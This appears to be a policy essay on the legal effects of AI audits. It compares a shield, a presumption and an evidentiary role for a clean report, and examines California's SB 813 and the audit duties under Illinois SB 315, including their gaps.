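An audit can fulfil a duty to be audited. It can also count as evidence that the company complied with some other rule, or create a presumption of compliance, which stands until someone disproves it. At the extreme, it can shield the company from liability even if the victim proves a fault.

Suppose the hiring tool passes a bias audit by mistake, and the vendor then discovers the fault. Fixing it would cost $2 million. If the vendor does nothing, 1,000 women will lose interviews over the next year and claim $5 million in total.

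| Effect of the clean report | Women's chance of winning | Vendor's expected damages | Check the audit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfils a duty | 60% | $3 million | Someone confirms that a qualified, independent auditor did the work |
| Counts as evidence | 45% | $2.25 million | The women's lawyers can read the working papers and question the auditor |
| Creates a presumption | 20% | $1 million | A regulator repeats random audits and can test the tool |
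| Shields from liability | 0% | $0 | A second auditor repeats the work before the shield applies |

The percentages are illustrative, but their order would be the same in a real case. With a presumption or a shield, repairing the fault costs the vendor more than it expects to pay in damages, so a vendor that cares only about money won't repair it.

An audit report that only fulfils a legal duty doesn't stop anyone from bringing a claim, though it can do harm if buyers and regulators stop making their own checks. If a court treats the report as evidence, the opposing party needs to see how the auditor worked, because a judge can't discount a weak audit without knowing that it is weak. If the report creates a presumption that the company complied, the burden of proof falls on challengers, who usually have less access to the evidence than the company does. To justify that presumption, a regulator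 should know from random backchecks how often such reports are wrong.

An audit that shields a company from liability needs the most checking, all of it before the shield is granted, because a victim who finds an error afterwards gains nothing. AI auditors still can't rule out that the company is deliberately deceiving them, so no current AI audit justifies a shield.

### The EU's presumption of conformity

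Under the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption comes from following the standard, not from passing an audit. But the hiring-tool vendor judges for itself whether it followed the standard, so in practice a mistaken self-assessment would give it the same presumption until an inspector found the mistake.

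This presumption is fairly safe because the inspector can demand the vendor's test data. It also covers only the AI Act's requirements, so it doesn't decide a discrimination claim. Authorities can act against a system that complies with the Act if it still endangers people's health, safety or rights. A presumption would do much more damage if a rejected applicant had to disprove it without the data.

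### How California's shield became evidence

The first version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have let California's Attorney General designate private certifiers, the forerunners of today's IVOs. A company sued for personal injury or property damage would have had a complete defence if the AI held a certification from one of these bodies at the time of the injury. The defence excluded only intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity".

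The committee imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems, and puts the vehicles on the road anyway, where one kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the software's developer, and the certifier would at worst lose its designation. The committee also pointed out that companies would have a reason not to examine certified products, since knowing about a danger might make the harm look intentional. The shield would therefore have discouraged the companies best placed to discover a false clean report from looking for one.

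Certifiers would also have competed for customers who wanted immunity, and the committee feared this competition would lower standards. Each certifier would have audited its own independence. The bill's sponsor, a non-profit called Fathom, expected only a handful of organisations to qualify and counted itself among them.

Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation and that the bill would encourage companies to follow current best practices. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts already consider whether a defendant followed good safety standards. The attorneys had the better argument, because the existing rule lets a careful company benefit from a good audit without stopping a victim from challenging a bad one.

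The bill's author agreed to replace the shield with a presumption. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the May version presumed that the developer of a certified product had taken reasonable care, unless the victim produced contrary evidence. It no longer protected the company operating the vehicles. But Fathom was still trying to interest other states in certification regimes that October, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described legal immunity as part of the idea.

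The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) includes a further amendment that the bill's author accepted in July 2026. The amendment made an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and the signed law keeps that wording. In court, the pedestrian's family could now present the company's internal warnings, and the developer could present the audit.

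### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois law has the first effect, a duty to be audited. The state's House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. This definition almost certainly excludes a vendor that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model, and a developer that matches a covered model's abilities with less computation than the threshold.

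From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The audit covers Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to do the following:

- Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.
- Publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of its risk assessments.
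- Send the state regular summaries of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.
- Make no materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about following the framework.

An auditor could report full compliance with Section 10 by a developer that had concealed an incident from the state, because the duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the Act.

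The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the audit's result.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it published under the Act. But it can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers and anyone re-examining the audit later with little to read. The Act doesn't require the developer to keep a separate set of the papers for later review.

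The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose conflicts of interest. The Act doesn't define substantial compliance or require the auditor to state a level of assurance. Auditors might disagree about whether to report a safety test done a week late as a deviation.

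The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

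The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, publishes false statements or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A thorough audit may cost $1 million or more, so a developer could save money by skipping the first one and paying the fine. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that.

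### Can the state see the unredacted report?

Law firms differ on whether the state receives the full audit report. Cooley (2026) lists a redacted version for the public and "the audit report" for the state, which suggests that officials receive the full text. The Californian committee's analysis likewise refers to state access to audit reports without mentioning redactions. Wilson Sonsini, however, writes that the state receives the redacted report, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see more.

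The statute supports the second reading. Section 10(d)(4) has the developer send "a copy of the redacted report" to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It also lets both request access to the report, but only "with redactions". The Act therefore gives the state no right to the unredacted report.

Section 15 may also have caused some of the confusion. It exempts from freedom-of-information requests any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the two state bodies, so legislators evidently expected that the state might sometimes hold one. A developer could hand one over voluntarily. The Attorney General could also seek one as evidence in a lawsuit, since the Act leaves existing legal powers in place, but would first need grounds to sue. The state may never find those grounds if the evidence of a violation is in the redacted passages.

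### If the auditor is wrong

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for dangerous hacking skills before employees use it widely. In March 2029 the developer gives a new model to 2,000 employees, but doesn't test it until June. It shows the auditor the June test and the July decision to release the model, but not the records of who used the model in the spring. The auditor concludes that the developer substantially complied.

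An employee who assesses such risks could report the violation to the state, and the Act forbids the developer from retaliating. The employee could also use the anonymous internal channel that the developer must provide, but managers who approved the early use might be slow to act on the report.

State officials could notice that the developer's summaries of internal risks don't mention the model until after June, but they would see why that matters only if they knew employees had been using it since March. The next year's auditor could find the violation by starting from the access records and checking whether each model in use had a test, but would probably miss it again by starting from the tests.

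A serious accident might also expose the error. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. An accidental cyberattack by the model that did $200 million of damage and injured nobody would usually not qualify, because property damage counts only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion of it. Customers and the public see only the redacted report, so they would have almost no chance of learning about the error.

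If the Attorney General did find out, the developer could face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The Act doesn't let the clean report block the case, though a court might weigh it as evidence. The report could also help a developer accused of making false statements, since the Act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption might cover a developer that honestly repeated its auditor's mistake, but it would not cover one that had hidden the records.

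The Act sets no penalty for the auditor. The developer could sue for careless work, but would not want to if it benefited from the error. Outsiders who relied on the report may be unable to sue for negligence. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who negligently certified a company's accounts were not liable for negligence to a lender who relied on the certification, though they could be liable for fraud. Courts in other states have set different limits on who can sue, and none has yet set them for an audit under the Illinois Act.

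### Disclosure without an audit

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither requires an outside audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required one every year, with the results going to the Attorney General, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

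| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Own whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

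*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. But officials can verify only what they have the staff and evidence to examine. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) argues that without third-party verification, the law may be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. The example of the late test supports this, because in California and New York nobody outside the company would have a duty to compare the framework with the access records. Officials would probably learn of the violation only from an employee or an accident.

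The Illinois audits could help these states too, because developers must publish the redacted reports. If an auditor finds that a developer broke a framework it also uses in California, California's Attorney General has a reason to investigate. Cooley warns clients for this reason that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators." Helping regulators in this way is a benefit of the audits, but it also gives developers another motive to prefer a lenient auditor or to redact heavily.

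Illinois's audit requirement may not last in its present form. Wilson Sonsini thinks the requirement makes the state's law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the other two laws. Developers could also comply by following a federal law that the state designates as equivalent, but only if that law requires comparable audits.

### Judging a company by its own framework

The Illinois Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including how the developer sets danger thresholds and protects its model weights. It doesn't set the thresholds itself. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that gives useful help with a biological weapon in more than 1% of tests, and another sets its limit at 50%. The first would fail its audit if it released a model that helps in 2% of tests, while the second would pass with a model that helps in 40%.

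An audit against a company's own framework can therefore show that the company kept its promises, but not that they were adequate. It may encourage weaker promises, because a vague or lenient framework is easier to follow. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification, but it has 30 days to do so. It could raise its limit from 1% to 50% and release a riskier model before the public learned of the change. The auditor should check which version applied on the day of the release and when the company approved it.

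Auditors can still identify some inadequate frameworks. They can report that a required subject is missing or that a promise is too vague to test. They can also check the framework against Section 10, which bans misleading statements. A developer that publicly calls its safeguards effective while its own tests show that they fail has violated that section, even if it followed its framework exactly.

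Nobody has agreed on the right thresholds, and waiting for agreement would leave even basic promises unchecked. That is a good reason to begin with companies' own frameworks, provided that auditors state plainly in their reports what they did not judge. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, licensed auditors would assess twice a year whether a developer's framework and risk controls are adequate. Auditors could honestly disagree about that, so regulators would need to publish their reasons as well as their verdicts.

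### Unearned credibility

Critics of AI audits worry that a clean report gives a company credibility it hasn't earned. In the earlier example of 1,000 tools, a buyer might assume the risk is 6% when the auditor caught nothing and the risk is still 20%. That buyer is worse off than one who never saw a report and knew to be careful. Regulators can make the same mistake by inspecting audited companies less often.

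The business groups that oppose audit mandates share some of this concern. The Business Software Alliance prefers impact assessments and risk management programmes to third-party audits. But companies usually carry these out themselves, so relying on them would remove the outside auditor without solving the credibility problem.

Supporters reply that a signed opinion means there is someone to hold responsible. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* says the Illinois law requires an outside party to examine whether the company followed its safety plan and "sign its name to the answer". A named auditor has a reputation to lose, and an investigator knows whom to question, neither of which is true of an unsigned statement in a company's own safety report.

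How far a regulator can rely on the reply depends on the consequences for the person who signs it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other industry groups made a similar point when they opposed AB 1405 and asked for auditors who face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. Illinois requires the signature but sets no penalty for signing a false report. The risk to the signer's reputation won't make up for the missing penalty if the errors stay in redacted passages.

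Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue an accountant who certified misleading accounts in the documents for a public share sale, and to avoid liability the accountant has to prove that it investigated reasonably. Illinois could borrow part of that rule by letting its Attorney General fine an auditor who signs a false report without doing reasonable work. The state would also need a right to see the unredacted report and the working papers, because without them it could rarely prove that the work was unreasonable.
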